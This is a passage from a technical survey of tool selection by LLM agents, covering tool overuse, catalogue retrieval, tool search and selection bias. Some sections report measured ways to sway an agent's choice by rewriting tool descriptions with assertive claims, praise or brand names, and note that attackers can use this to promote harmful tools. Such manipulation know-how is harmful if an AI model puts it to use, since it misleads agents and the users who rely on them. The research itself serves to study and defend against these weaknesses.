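Zeng and colleagues define overuse as calling a tool when the model's own knowledge is enough for a correct answer, or when the call adds no information. They tested models on school maths problems with a Python interpreter available, and classed a problem as simple for a given model if the model solved it in at least half of eight attempts without tools. Gemini 3 made 0.86 calls per simple problem and 0.88 per complex one, so difficulty hardly affected how often it used the tool. Access to the tool raised its accuracy on complex problems from 11.9% to 62.9%,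 but lowered it on simple ones from 98.0% to 86.5%.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the losses on simple problems to the clutter that calls add to the context, but that can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.2 lost 4.3 points while making only 0.10 calls per problem, so over 40% of its calls would have had to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Offering a tool may do harm even when the model doesn't call it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) reports that offering a related but unnecessary tool cut the answer rate of six models from 98.2% to 63.5%. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, fell from 99.4% to 23.4% although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. A planner that declines to call the tool can still incur this loss, which a developer can avoid by not offering the tool.

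Zeng and colleagues propose two causes for the overuse. The first is that models underestimate their own knowledge. The team ran each problem 1,024 times without tools to measure how reliably a model could solve it, and found that models did not call tools less often on problems they could solve more reliably. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without tools. In the invented example, a model that put its chance of remembering the Moon landing at 60% instead of 99% would search every time.

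The second cause is training that rewards only the final answer. This sets `λ` to zero, so even a tiny gain in accuracy justifies a call. During such training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model went from making 2.2 calls per problem to making 6.8.

To correct the underestimate, the team trained models on pairs of correct solutions to prefer the one with fewer tool calls. ReTool-32B, a model trained to use tools for maths, made 82.8% fewer calls, and its accuracy rose by 3 points. Qwen3-8B made only 22.7% fewer, with a 1-point rise in accuracy. ReTool-32B's calls fell from 2.5 to 0.5 per problem on school maths but only from 3.1 to 2.5 on a 2025 competition paper, so the training mostly removed calls where tools mattered least.

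To correct the reward, the researchers deducted 0.05 for each tool call in a correct solution. A 7-billion-parameter model then made 66.7% fewer calls, and its average accuracy fell by 1.1 points. A 32-billion-parameter model made 60.7% fewer, and its average accuracy rose by 0.9 points. On one competition exam, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 40.0% to 35.8%. All of these experiments used maths problems and Python, so the remedies may work less well for web search.

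The first cause, that models misjudge what they know, seems to contradict the When2Tool paper, which argues that they know but don't act on it. But Zeng and colleagues infer misjudgement from behaviour, and a model would behave the same way if it contained accurate information about its abilities and didn't use it. Cheng and colleagues' results favour the second account, because in most of the wrong decisions they traced, the need classifier was right and the model's action didn't match. However, Wu and colleagues found that models often answer wrongly when asked outright whether they need help. Both accounts can be true if information about need exists in the hidden state but affects neither the model's self-assessment nor its choice of action. Training that never penalises tool calls would do little to connect that information to either.

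The lack of a penalty for tool calls can't explain why models sometimes fail to call a tool they need, since a reward for right answers should discourage that. Zeng and colleagues found that Gemini 3 and Qwen3-8B often called no tool on problems they almost never solved without one, apparently because they overestimated their own abilities.

### Old results

A planner may also have an earlier tool result in its context and must judge whether it is still valid. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested this in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025; Findings of ACL 2026), using conversations in 76 scenarios, from airline baggage rules to stock prices. Each conversation ended with a question that an earlier result could answer if nothing had changed. The researchers varied the time before that question, asked people whether the assistant should call the tool again, and kept the cases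 where people clearly agreed.

Each model's score was the average of its success rates where people wanted a tool call and where they didn't, so a model that always called would get 50%. Without timestamps, the models had no way to tell how much time had passed, and the best of the 18 scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Most models called more often when given timestamps, whether or not people wanted a call. They also called more in longer conversations, as if the number of messages were a measure of time.

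An assistant makes one of the two errors when it quotes a share price from three hours ago, and the other when it looks up the radius of the Earth twice. A general reminder that time had passed barely helped. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but few other models, while training on the human preferences brought large gains, even in scenarios left out of the training. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, so current models may score differently.

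### Needless calls as checks

Some calls that look redundant are worth making because the first answer might be wrong. If a second search would correct an error in one case out of ten, it adds 10 points to the left side of the inequality, though finding that error requires running the other nine searches too.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) corrupted one tool result in each of 118 data tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 89% of the tasks when it did each one once and on 100% when it did each one twice, which took about twice as long. When it was told to verify its work but not to redo the whole task, it succeeded on only 90%. The second attempt could get clean data because the corruption happened just once per task. Repeating the task would not catch a mistake that the tool made every time.

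Checking matters more when a tool changes something. If a payment request times out, the payment may still have gone through, and a planner that retries without checking could pay twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents became more reliable when they checked the state of the outside system before retrying.

Checking an answer with a tool can also do harm if the model trusts the tool too much. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models plausible but false tool results. The models adopted 68.0% of the false web search results, and false results often replaced answers the models had got right without tools.

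Few excess calls, meaning those beyond what a user's request requires, seem to be checks. In *OverAct* (2026), only 9% of excess calls served to confirm something, while half gathered extra information related to the request. People who reviewed 340 excess calls judged 71.2% unwanted and 11.8% wanted. A developer can therefore cut many excess calls without losing the checks, provided the method can distinguish checks from other calls. *CARE-PO* (2026), which found 61.0% of a small model's calls removable, offers one setting for efficiency and another that keeps extra checking calls.

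## Finding the right tools in a large catalogue

When a catalogue contains thousands of tools, the scaffold has to leave most of their descriptions out of the context, and the planner can choose only from the tools whose descriptions are included.

### Why the planner can't see every tool

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of an assistant connected to five MCP servers. The descriptions of GitHub's 35 tools take up about 26,000 tokens, and those of Slack's 11 tools take up 21,000. Three monitoring services add 12 tools and 8,000 tokens. In total, the 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. Anthropic has seen tool descriptions reach 134,000 tokens in its own systems.

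Some catalogues are too large to fit in a model's context window. Arcade, a company that runs tools for AI agents, offers about 8,200 of them. According to Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, the tools' descriptions total 1.76 million tokens, more than any model the team evaluated can hold.

Long lists also lead to mistakes. Anthropic reports that these are especially common when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Tool search tool*, Claude gets worse at choosing tools once the list reaches 30 to 50.

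In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model from Alibaba's Qwen family chose tools as the list grew longer. On ToolBench, a public set of tools and requests, the model picked the right tool 92.4% of the time from a list of 15 and 78.2% of the time from a list of 640. With Alibaba Cloud's own tools, the list no longer fitted in the model's context once it reached 752 tools. Longer lists also made the model more likely to call no tool at all, with the rate rising from 8% to 19% in one test.

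### How retrieval works

Most systems narrow the catalogue by retrieval, the technique behind search engines. Before any request arrives, the system indexes the tool descriptions by meaning, by keyword, or both. An embedding model turns each description into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. A keyword index records which words appear in which descriptions.

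When a request comes in, the system turns it into a vector `q` and compares it with each description's vector `d`, usually by cosine similarity:

`cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)`

The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. A keyword method such as BM25 scores each description by the words it shares with the request, giving rare words more weight. The system ranks the tools by score and adds the top `k` descriptions to the planner's context. The planner then picks from those tools and writes the arguments as usual.

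Vectors can match "start a virtual machine" to "launch a compute instance", which share only the word "a". Keywords are better at exact matches, such as a product code in a tool's name. Li and colleagues use both, and merge the two rankings with a formula called reciprocal rank fusion:

`score = 1 / (c + rank_vector) + 1 / (c + rank_keyword)`

The constant `c` limits how much a single first place counts. If `c` is 60, a tool that comes second in both rankings scores 0.0323 and beats one that comes first in one and fifth in the other, which scores 0.0318.

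In a catalogue of 3,616 Alibaba Cloud tools, combining vector and keyword search put the right tool among the top 15 for 98.2% of requests, compared with 83.1% for vectors alone and 67.7% for keywords alone. Even with the combined method, the planner chose the right tool only 81.6% of the time. So in at least 16% of cases, the search found the right tool but the planner picked another of the 15.

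Retrieval often fails because users and developers use different words. A developer might describe a database tool called `execute_query` as running a query against the configured database, while a user asks for dashboard figures. Microsoft's *Tool search* describes a feature that lets developers attach extra search terms to a tool without showing them to the planner. Adding these terms improved the retrieval hit rate by about 56% and final accuracy by about 55%, but accuracy was still about 4% lower than when the model was given the whole catalogue.

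Tian and Guan (2026) automate this step in *Toollery*. A language model reads each tool's description and writes three requests that a user might make, and the system indexes those too. They tested it on 3,396 real requests to an in-car system with 220 tools. Each request needed two or three tools, and the share for which the planner chose exactly the right set rose from 16.3% to 26.8%.

### Finding every tool a task needs

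The usual measure of retrieval is recall at `k`. If `R` is the set of tools a request needs and `L_k` is the top `k` results, then

`recall@k = |R ∩ L_k| / |R|`

averaged over all requests. Completeness at `k` is stricter. It is the share of requests for which `L_k` contains every tool in `R`.

Partee and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to find an issue in a project tracker and then edit it. If retrieval returns only the editing tool, recall is 50%, but the agent can't find the issue and the task fails. Across ten such requests, a system that finds one of the two tools every time has 50% recall and 0% completeness. A system that finds both tools for five requests and neither for the other five has the same recall but 50% completeness.

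The gap grows with the number of tools a task needs. If a task needs six and retrieval has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, it finds all six only about 53% of the time.

*Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (Zhang, 2026) compared nine retrieval methods on two sets of tasks, most of which need several tools. AppWorld simulates everyday apps with 456 tools, and its median request needs six. MCP-Bench uses 257 tools from real MCP servers. The table shows five of the nine methods, with up to 16 tools retrieved.

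| Method | AppWorld recall (%) | AppWorld completeness (%) | MCP-Bench completeness (%) | Model calls per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25) | 18.8 | 0.0 | 12.6 | 0 |
| Vectors (best of two models) | 33.6 | 6.4 | 33.0 | 0 |
| Model splits the request, then vectors | 41.7 | 3.5 | 35.9 | 1 |
| AnyTool | 75.7 | 30.1 | 39.8 | 31–38 |
| COLT | 70.2 | 32.8 | 58.3 | 0 |

AnyTool has a language model browse the catalogue app by app, which took about five minutes per request. The model usually found the tool the request pointed to, but stopped before finding the tools that supply that tool's inputs. COLT learns which tools belong together. It is fast, but it needs example requests labelled with the right tools from the same catalogue, and a new or changing catalogue may not have any. Over half of the tools COLT missed on AppWorld ranked between 17th and 50th, so a longer shortlist would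 have caught them.

Zhang then gave an agent COLT's top 16 tools for each of 60 AppWorld tasks. The agent completed all 21 tasks for which those 16 included every tool needed, but only 2 of the other 39. The 21 may have been easier, but when Zhang supplied the correct tools for the other 39, the agent completed 26 of them, so missing tools explain most of the failures. The agent couldn't search again, which makes this a harsher test than many real systems face. Each catalogue was roughly 60,000 tokens and would have fitted in the model's context, but Zhang compared only ways of retrieving tools. The study therefore leaves open whether retrieval works better than showing the model every tool at this size.

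A high average score can hide these failures, because benchmarks contain many requests that need only one tool. On ToolRet, a benchmark of 7,961 requests, one vector method had 67.2% completeness on requests that needed one tool and 30.3% on requests that needed more. COLT's publicly released retriever did slightly worse on single-tool requests, at 64.2%, but better on multi-tool requests, at 37.7%.

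### Letting the model search

The scaffold can also let the planner search for tools itself. In the feature Anthropic released in November 2025, Claude's context starts with a search tool and perhaps a few tools that Claude needs constantly. When Claude needs another tool, it writes a query in ordinary words or as a text pattern to match. The system returns up to five tools by default and adds their full descriptions to the context. In Anthropic's example, this reduced the context used before work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

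Anthropic reported that in internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 gained less because it was already much more accurate with the full list.

Later results support the savings more clearly than the accuracy gains. *GPT-5.4 Computer Use and Tool Search in Codex CLI* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its own version on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected. Token use fell by 47%, with no loss of accuracy and apparently no gain.

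Partee and colleagues compared giving an agent a fixed list of 100 tools with letting it search the same 100. In OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent completed 273 of 327 sessions with the list and 276 with search. In Claude Code, running Sonnet 5, it completed 76 of 81 with the list and 74 with search. These models seem to handle a list of 100 tools well enough, even if older models had trouble with 50.

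Search reduced input tokens by 17% in Codex and 40% in Claude Code. Bills fell by only 5.5% and 21.8%, because providers charge much less for text they have recently processed. The Codex saving could be due to chance. Codex workflows with three searches used a median of 32% more input than with the fixed list, because the model has to process the conversation again after each search.

Search can often miss the right tool in a much larger catalogue. Gustin (2025), in *We Threw 4,000 Tools at Anthropic's New Tool Search. Here's What Happened*, tried 25 tasks shortly after the feature came out. Arcade, which published this small test and sells a competing product, reported that the right tool appeared in the results for 14 tasks with pattern matching and 16 with keywords. Arcade's own system also often misses needed tools. On ToolRet, which has over 44,000 tools, it put every needed tool in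 the top ten for 45.2% of requests, compared with 28.8% for BM25.

A planner that searches for tools also has to recognise which ones it lacks. In the Codex sessions, the first search returned every required tool 93% of the time, though the catalogue held only 100 tools. Across the sessions, first searches missed 24 required tools. Partee and colleagues attribute only one of these misses to the ranking and most to how the agent divided up the task.

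Despite these limits, tool search is becoming standard. Anthropic turns it on by default in its software for building agents, and GitHub does the same in its Copilot command-line agent for models that support it.

### Trying several tools before choosing one

Sometimes a planner can't tell from the descriptions which tool is right. If a company keeps records in three databases, the planner may have to search each one to find which holds the answer. A planner that tries them in turn may stop at the first failure, or fill its context with the results of failed searches.

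Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani (2026), in *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively*, propose a method called BRIA, short for "branch, inspect, adopt". When two or more candidates could meet the same need, the scaffold opens a separate branch for each. A branch receives the task and the results so far, but can't see what the other branches do. It can find and run further tools, and it returns a conclusion with evidence from its own calls. The main planner compares the branches and keeps only the results it finds useful.

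In one test, a user asked for the title and price of a video game bought on a particular date but didn't say where the records were. One BRIA branch searched a film database and found nothing. The other searched a store database and found the purchase among the customer records. MCP-Zero, an earlier method that investigates candidates one at a time, stopped after finding a plausible record that didn't name the game.

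Mazhar and colleagues tested BRIA on 75 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with a catalogue of 1,897 tools. On MCP-Atlas, which uses real servers, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.8 with BRIA and 75.4 with MCP-Zero. GPT-6 Luna gained only 1.9 points and GLM-5.3-Flash 2.9. On PlanBench-XL, which simulates retail tasks that need long chains of tools, the gain over MCP-Zero ranged from zero to 6.7 points (five tasks), and BRIA used less than half as many input tokens.

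Branching can't account for all of this, because in full runs with GPT-6 Luna, BRIA branched on only 24.5% of PlanBench-XL tasks and 31.0% of MCP-Atlas tasks. BRIA also searches again whenever the planner identifies a missing tool. In one PlanBench-XL task, the user gives a shipment number and asks when a refund was completed. The planner has to find the order, then the return request, an internal review, the refund and finally the completion time. The user's question gives little hint of the tools needed for the steps in between. When 50 tools were retrieved once, at the start, none of the three models solved any of the 75 tasks.

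On PlanBench-XL, finding the right tools was evidently much harder than using them. Even with repeated searches, BRIA retrieved a complete set of tools for GPT-6 Luna on only 83 of the 327 tasks, compared with 68 for MCP-Zero. When given the right tools directly, the three models solved between 76% and 100% of the sampled tasks.

BRIA's branches may use only tools that read information. If two branches could each place an order, the customer might get both orders, and discarding a branch's results wouldn't cancel its order.

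### When tools interfere with each other

A shorter list doesn't help much if the tools on it clash. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* uses the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools that work well alone make a system less effective together. In its example, a developer adds GitHub's MCP server to an agent system that already has a web browser and a command line. The system now has three ways to do the same job, and they don't share their state. Switching to a different version of the code in the browser, for instance, doesn't switch it on the command line, so a planner that moves between them may act on the wrong version.

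In 2025, Microsoft examined 1,470 MCP servers and found 775 tools whose names clashed with another tool's. The most common name was `search`, which appeared on 32 servers. If an application connects to two of these servers, the name alone doesn't identify which tool the planner selected. Some software stops with an error, while Claude Code adds a prefix to each name.

Prefixes don't help the planner decide between `google_search`, `search_google` and `web_search`. Retrieval may make this harder because it ranks tools by similarity to the request. It therefore tends to return near-duplicates together, which can leave no room for a different tool that the task also needs.

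Tools also differ in how they report problems. Among 5,983 results that servers had not marked as errors, GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 described an error. A planner or scaffold that relied on the error marker would have treated those 3,536 as successes. Microsoft also found a tool whose results averaged 557,766 tokens, so one call could use up all the tokens that retrieval had saved.

### Tools the planner never sees

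Retrieval can filter out a tool before the planner sees that it exists. OpenAI's *Tool search* reduces this risk by showing the model the name and description of each group of tools from the start, but it warns that discovery still "depends on finding the relevant tool".

When a search in Anthropic's system matches nothing, Claude receives an empty list and no error. The catalogue may contain no such tool, or the query may have used the wrong words. Systems like Alibaba's and Arcade's first remove the tools a user isn't allowed to use and then rank the rest, so the right tool may also exist but be hidden from that user. An empty list looks the same in each case, so a planner could wrongly tell the user that the task is impossible.

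Microsoft notes that people often need rarely used tools when the stakes are high, such as when replacing a compromised password or recovering from a failed software release. Failures to retrieve these tools barely change an average over all requests. Microsoft's system automatically keeps each user's most frequently used tools in view, but this doesn't help with an emergency tool that nobody has needed yet, so developers have to pin such tools by hand.

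Ranking also depends on the tools' descriptions, so whoever writes them, honest or not, has some control over which tools planners see.

A planner's choices are harder to judge afterwards when it saw only some of the available tools. Suppose the trace shows a planner searching the web for a figure in the company's own database. It may have chosen badly, or the database tool may never have reached its context. A reviewer can't tell which from a list of the tools it ran, and also needs the queries used to search the catalogue and the tools each query returned.

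## Choosing between similar tools

When several tools in its context could do the same job, a planner has to choose by their descriptions. It usually has no record of how often each tool fails, how slow it is or whether its answers are right. If two weather services have the same description and one has stopped working, the planner can't tell which until it calls one.

This matters more because planners don't spread their calls evenly over tools that look alike. Tool-selection bias is a steady preference for one tool over others that would serve equally well. ChatGPT's strong preferences in Chameleon aren't clearly an example, because those tools did different jobs, and measuring the bias requires tools that do the same job.

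### Measuring the bias

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) assembled such a set from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for web services. They grouped services that perform the same task, such as forecasting the weather or turning addresses into map coordinates. GPT-4 flagged services that didn't belong, and the researchers checked the groups by hand. This left 10 groups of five services each. For each group, GPT-4 wrote 100 requests that any of the five services could answer, and the researchers removed those that favoured one provider.

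Each model received each request five times. The list of services rotated by one place each time, so every service appeared once in every position. That gives 500 choices per cluster. The researchers then compared the share of calls that each service received with an even split:

`δ = ½ × Σ |P_i − 1/K|`

`K` is the number of services, and `P_i` is the share of calls that went to service `i`. Statisticians call `δ` the total variation distance. Suppose five services receive 60%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the calls. An even split would give each 20%, so the first is 40 points too high and the other four are each 10 points too low. These gaps add up to 80 points, and half of that gives a `δ` of 0.4. The formula halves the total because each extra call to one service is a missing call to another. A score of 0.4 means that 40% of the calls would have to go to a different service to make the split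 even. With five services, the maximum is 0.8, when one of them gets every call.

The same formula measures bias towards positions in the list. A planner that always picks the top tool will call every service equally often over the five rotations, so its bias towards a service is 0 and its bias towards a position is 0.8. These scores are reversed for a planner that always picks the same service, wherever it is listed.

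The seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, had both biases to different degrees:

| Model | Bias towards a service | Bias towards a position | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
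| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 had the weakest preference for particular services and the strongest for particular positions in the tool list. Its position score of 0.504 is equivalent to choosing the tool in one position about 70% of the time and spreading the remaining choices evenly. Qwen3 235B was the least influenced by position but had stronger preferences among services. Shuffling the list before every request would stop DeepSeek's position preference from benefiting any one supplier, but it would do little about Qwen's preference for particular services.

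The average in the last column can understate the share of choices that would have to change to make selection fair. A planner that always took the top tool would average only 0.4, although 80% of its choices would have to change. DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 mini are close to that average, at 0.377. Blankenstein and colleagues read averages of 0.3 to 0.4 as the share of choices that would have to change, but that reading is right only for the separate scores.

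The bias also varied between tasks. In the map-coordinates cluster, every model heavily favoured one service, and some services received ten times as many calls as others. In the cluster for identifying a text's language, calls were spread more evenly. Models relied more on position when no service stood out. Five of the seven models, all except GPT-3.5-turbo and ToolLLaMA, tended to favour the same services. Suppliers in these marketplaces often earn money per request, so a preference shared by several models could shift income from one company to another for no good reason.

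Newer models also favour tools in certain list positions, though not always the first. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini a choice between two tools with identical listings. Both models picked the first tool about 86% of the time. In an earlier, exploratory experiment with two neutral descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first tool only 21% of the time. A fixed order would therefore help different suppliers depending on the customer's model.

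### Where the preferences come from

Blankenstein and colleagues looked for features of the 50 services that predicted how often models chose them. The best predictor was how closely a service's description matched the user's request in meaning. The correlation was 0.41 for Qwen3 and 0.33 for Gemini, but only 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini, which could easily be chance with so few services. The number of arguments and the description's length and readability had little consistent effect. A linear model with all seven features explained only 14% of the variation in GPT-4.1 mini's choices and 39% in ToolLLaMA's.

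To see whether the tool descriptions affected the choices, the researchers then replaced parts of them with random text and measured how far the shares moved from their original values, using the same distance as before. Scrambling the explanatory texts and argument descriptions of all the tools moved Gemini's shares by 0.450. Scrambling only the text of the most popular service in each cluster moved them by 0.419, and swapping the texts of the most and least popular services moved them by 0.338. Scrambling names had smaller and more erratic effects, and scrambling argument descriptions had the smallest effects. GPT-3.5 was less sensitive overall but also responded more to the explanatory text than to names or arguments.

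These averages hide large differences between clusters. Swapping the two texts reversed the services' popularity in one cluster but made hardly any difference in another, where something else must have determined the choice.

Scrambling all the text made the models' choices less even, when it should have made them more even if the text were the only source of bias. With almost no meaning left in the descriptions, Gemini's distance from an even split rose to between 0.42 and 0.43. The models evidently had other biases, which Blankenstein and colleagues couldn't trace to anything a person would recognise as a reason.

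Training data is one possible source of a model's preference among similar tools. Researchers tested this by further training Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of invented blog posts, how-to guides and similar documents that repeatedly mentioned one language-identification service. The service's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training and reached 12.8% by the end. That is roughly a twentyfold increase, but still below the 20% the service would have received in an even split. Repeated exposure can therefore make a model use a service it had rarely chosen, though the experiment doesn't show that exposure alone can make a service the dominant favourite.

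### Writing descriptions that win

Since planners respond so strongly to tool descriptions, suppliers can gain calls by rewriting theirs. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this gain in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*. They took questions that each come with one suitable tool from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calling, and added a second tool with the same interface but an edited description. They ran every case twice, once with each tool listed first, and counted a tool as used only if the model called it with correct arguments and never with incorrect ones.

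Assertive wording had the largest effect of any single edit. GPT-4.1 used tools with assertive descriptions up to seven times as often as the originals. Claiming that a tool was "actively maintained" and mentioning companies such as OpenAI and Google were also effective at increasing use. When several edits were combined, both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the edited tools more than ten times as often as the originals.

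Faghih and colleagues then compared the most effective edits against each other across 17 models. Assertive wording and the combined edit won most often. Claims of active maintenance were especially effective on proprietary models, while company names and numerical claims had subtler effects. Larger models and those trained to reason at length were still vulnerable. None of these edits changed what the tool did, and the planner could not check whether anyone maintained it.

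Some edits might work because they contain information. To separate information from praise, Wang built listings out of interchangeable blocks and used a script to confirm that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about capabilities. The praise was of four kinds: superlatives ("A world-class weather forecast tool"), claims of popularity, endorsements by experts, and promises that users would be delighted. Each trial offered two tools and required the model to call one of them. Adding all four kinds of praise raised a tool's share of calls by 44 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano and 43 with GPT-5.4-mini.

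With nano, a checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, raised a tool's share by 28 points, compared with 31 points for a single superlative. Combined praise also raised the share, by 35 and 31 points, on three types of task that Wang held back until the analysis was fixed. No single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect on those tasks. Wang treats the results as provisional until independent raters have checked the praise for hidden factual claims.

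By contrast, *BiasBusters* found that the number of promotional words in a description barely predicted a service's popularity. But Blankenstein and colleagues compared real services that differed in many ways at once, and those differences could easily have hidden a modest effect of praise. Wang's controlled experiment changed only the praise, so it is much better evidence that praise can sway a planner. The *BiasBusters* result suggests that praise wasn't the main thing separating one real service from another.

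Clear descriptions also help a tool get chosen. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) analysed 10,831 MCP servers and found widespread faults in their tool descriptions. Models were up to 260% more likely to choose servers that met its standard for accuracy, functionality, completeness and conciseness over equivalent rivals. Completeness mattered most when the user's request was specific. This influence is partly desirable, because an accurate description gives the model better grounds for choosing, but the service with the best-written description isn't necessarily the most reliable.

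Wang models the suppliers' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by praising its own tool whatever the others do. Once they all do so, their shares of traffic are equal again, but each has paid for the wording. In a catalogue of two tools, praise remains a supplier's best move unless it costs more than 92% of that supplier's fair share of traffic with nano, or 82% with mini. A few flattering sentences cost almost nothing, so planners will probably have to read many of them. Attackers can also use praise to promote a harmful tool, as section 9 explains.

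### When the preferred tool can't do the job

A model's preference between equivalent tools is often harmless to the user, as when two services return the same forecast at the same speed and price. The user loses out when the model picks a tool that can't do what the task needs. Measuring how unevenly a model spreads its calls can't reveal this error, because the comparison is meant to include only suitable tools.

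Wang tested the effect of praise by adding it to a tool whose limit made it inadequate for the task. When the limit concerned a region or language, nano and mini never picked the wrong tool, however much praise it had. When a numerical limit was too small, praise raised nano's rate of picking the tool from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. Wang separated the two types of limit after seeing the data, so the difference needs to be tested on new data.

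How often nano chose the wrong tool depended on the task. When asked to email 120 recipients, it had to choose between a tool limited to 3 recipients and one limited to 500. It never chose the wrong tool without praise, but did so 20% of the time with praise. When the request involved a 300 MB file and the tools' limits were 5 MB and 2 GB, nano chose the wrong tool in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it. Converting between units may have made the second comparison harder, though Wang notes that six tasks are too few to establish the cause.

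Putting the limits in separate labelled fields and removing the sales text raised nano's rate of correct choices from 49% to 88%. Most of that improvement came from weakening the influence of praise, since nano was already right 84% of the time when the limits were in ordinary sentences with no praise beside them. For mini, only removing the sales text helped. In the exploratory experiments, a "Sponsored" label reduced the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of five models, but a warning about commercial partners in the system message changed the choices of only one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Whoever runs the catalogue can therefore do more about praise than a developer who only warns the planner.

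In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) tested a wider range of mistakes. A canary tool is a copy of a real tool, altered to have one particular flaw. If a model calls it, the flaw suggests what the model overlooked. Anand and Chattaraj built 12 ordinary tools for weather, maths, files, web search and databases, and made six kinds of canary from them. Eight models attempted 120 tasks with no canaries, with the canaries chosen for that task, and with all six kinds at once. They attempted each version with the tools in three different orders, for 8,640 runs in total.

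The table covers the traps chosen for each task. It shows how often models called each kind of trap, as a percentage of the tasks that contained it. The commercial models are Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Trap | Flaw | Six commercial models, average | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage | Makes inflated claims about its power | 21.6 | 19.7 | 28.4 |
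| Prerequisite blindness | Needs a login that the description leaves out | 9.4 | 20.9 | 18.1 |
| Granularity trap | Handles one fixed case, such as a single city | 2.7 | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| Semantic decoy | Has a similar name but returns old stored data | 2.1 | 14.4 | 11.7 |
| Temporal decoy | Carries an outdated date or version | 0.9 | 25.5 | 16.7 |
| Parameter trap | Requires an input the planner can't supply | 0.8 | 24.5 | 29.2 |

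Four of the six weaknesses almost disappeared in the commercial models. Inflated claims still worked, and GPT-4.1 called a tool with such claims, known as a capability mirage, in 57.9% of the tasks that had one. When asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, it called `advanced_convert_units`, which was described as having "research-grade" power, instead of `convert_units`. GPT-5.2 also chose tools with hidden login requirements fairly often.

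Overall, the share of a task's tool calls that went to traps averaged 1.0% for Opus 4.8, 17.8% for GPT-5.2, 31.1% for GPT-4.1 and 37.8% for Llama. Anand and Chattaraj conclude that a provider's more capable model isn't reliably the safer one. Their example is Google, where the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 4.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, but that difference is well within the margin of error. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the more capable model did better. The large differences between providers are more convincing, although the study included only two models from each.

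Calling a capability mirage is less clearly a mistake than calling a tool that requires a missing access key. The planner had no evidence that the tool's description was false, and choosing a tool described as more accurate is defensible if it costs no more. The test detects a readiness to believe unsupported claims and to pick a more powerful tool than the task needs. This may do no harm in a unit conversion, but it is more worrying when the powerful tool also has wider access to files or accounts, which section 10 discusses.

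The researchers also tested whether strong models avoided the traps only because the wording gave them away. They toned down the most obvious phrases, so that the mirages, for example, promised only "extended precision". The average rate for the three most capable commercial models barely changed, from 7.9% to 7.5%, which suggests that they weren't just spotting suspicious phrases. GPT-4.1 still called the toned-down mirages in 49.2% of tasks, nearly as often as the originals.

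A planner can sometimes recover from a bad choice. When a model called a trap, 52% of runs succeeded if it later switched to a correct tool, compared with 16% if it didn't. Part of this gap probably reflects differences between models, since the stronger ones both recover and succeed more often. Opus 4.8 recovered in 82% of its trapped runs, though there were only 11 of them, and Llama in 18% of 162. Recovery also depends on detecting the mistake, which is easy when a tool returns a login error but harder when it returns old data that may look exactly like current data.

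### Whether an even split is the right goal

Blankenstein and colleagues propose to reduce the bias by taking the final choice away from the planner. A small model, Qwen3-14B, reads the list of tools and returns only those that can handle the request. The scaffold picks one of these at random and gives the planner only that tool. With GPT-4.1 mini as the planner, bias towards a service fell from 0.338 to 0.108, and bias towards a position in the list fell from 0.422 to 0.079.

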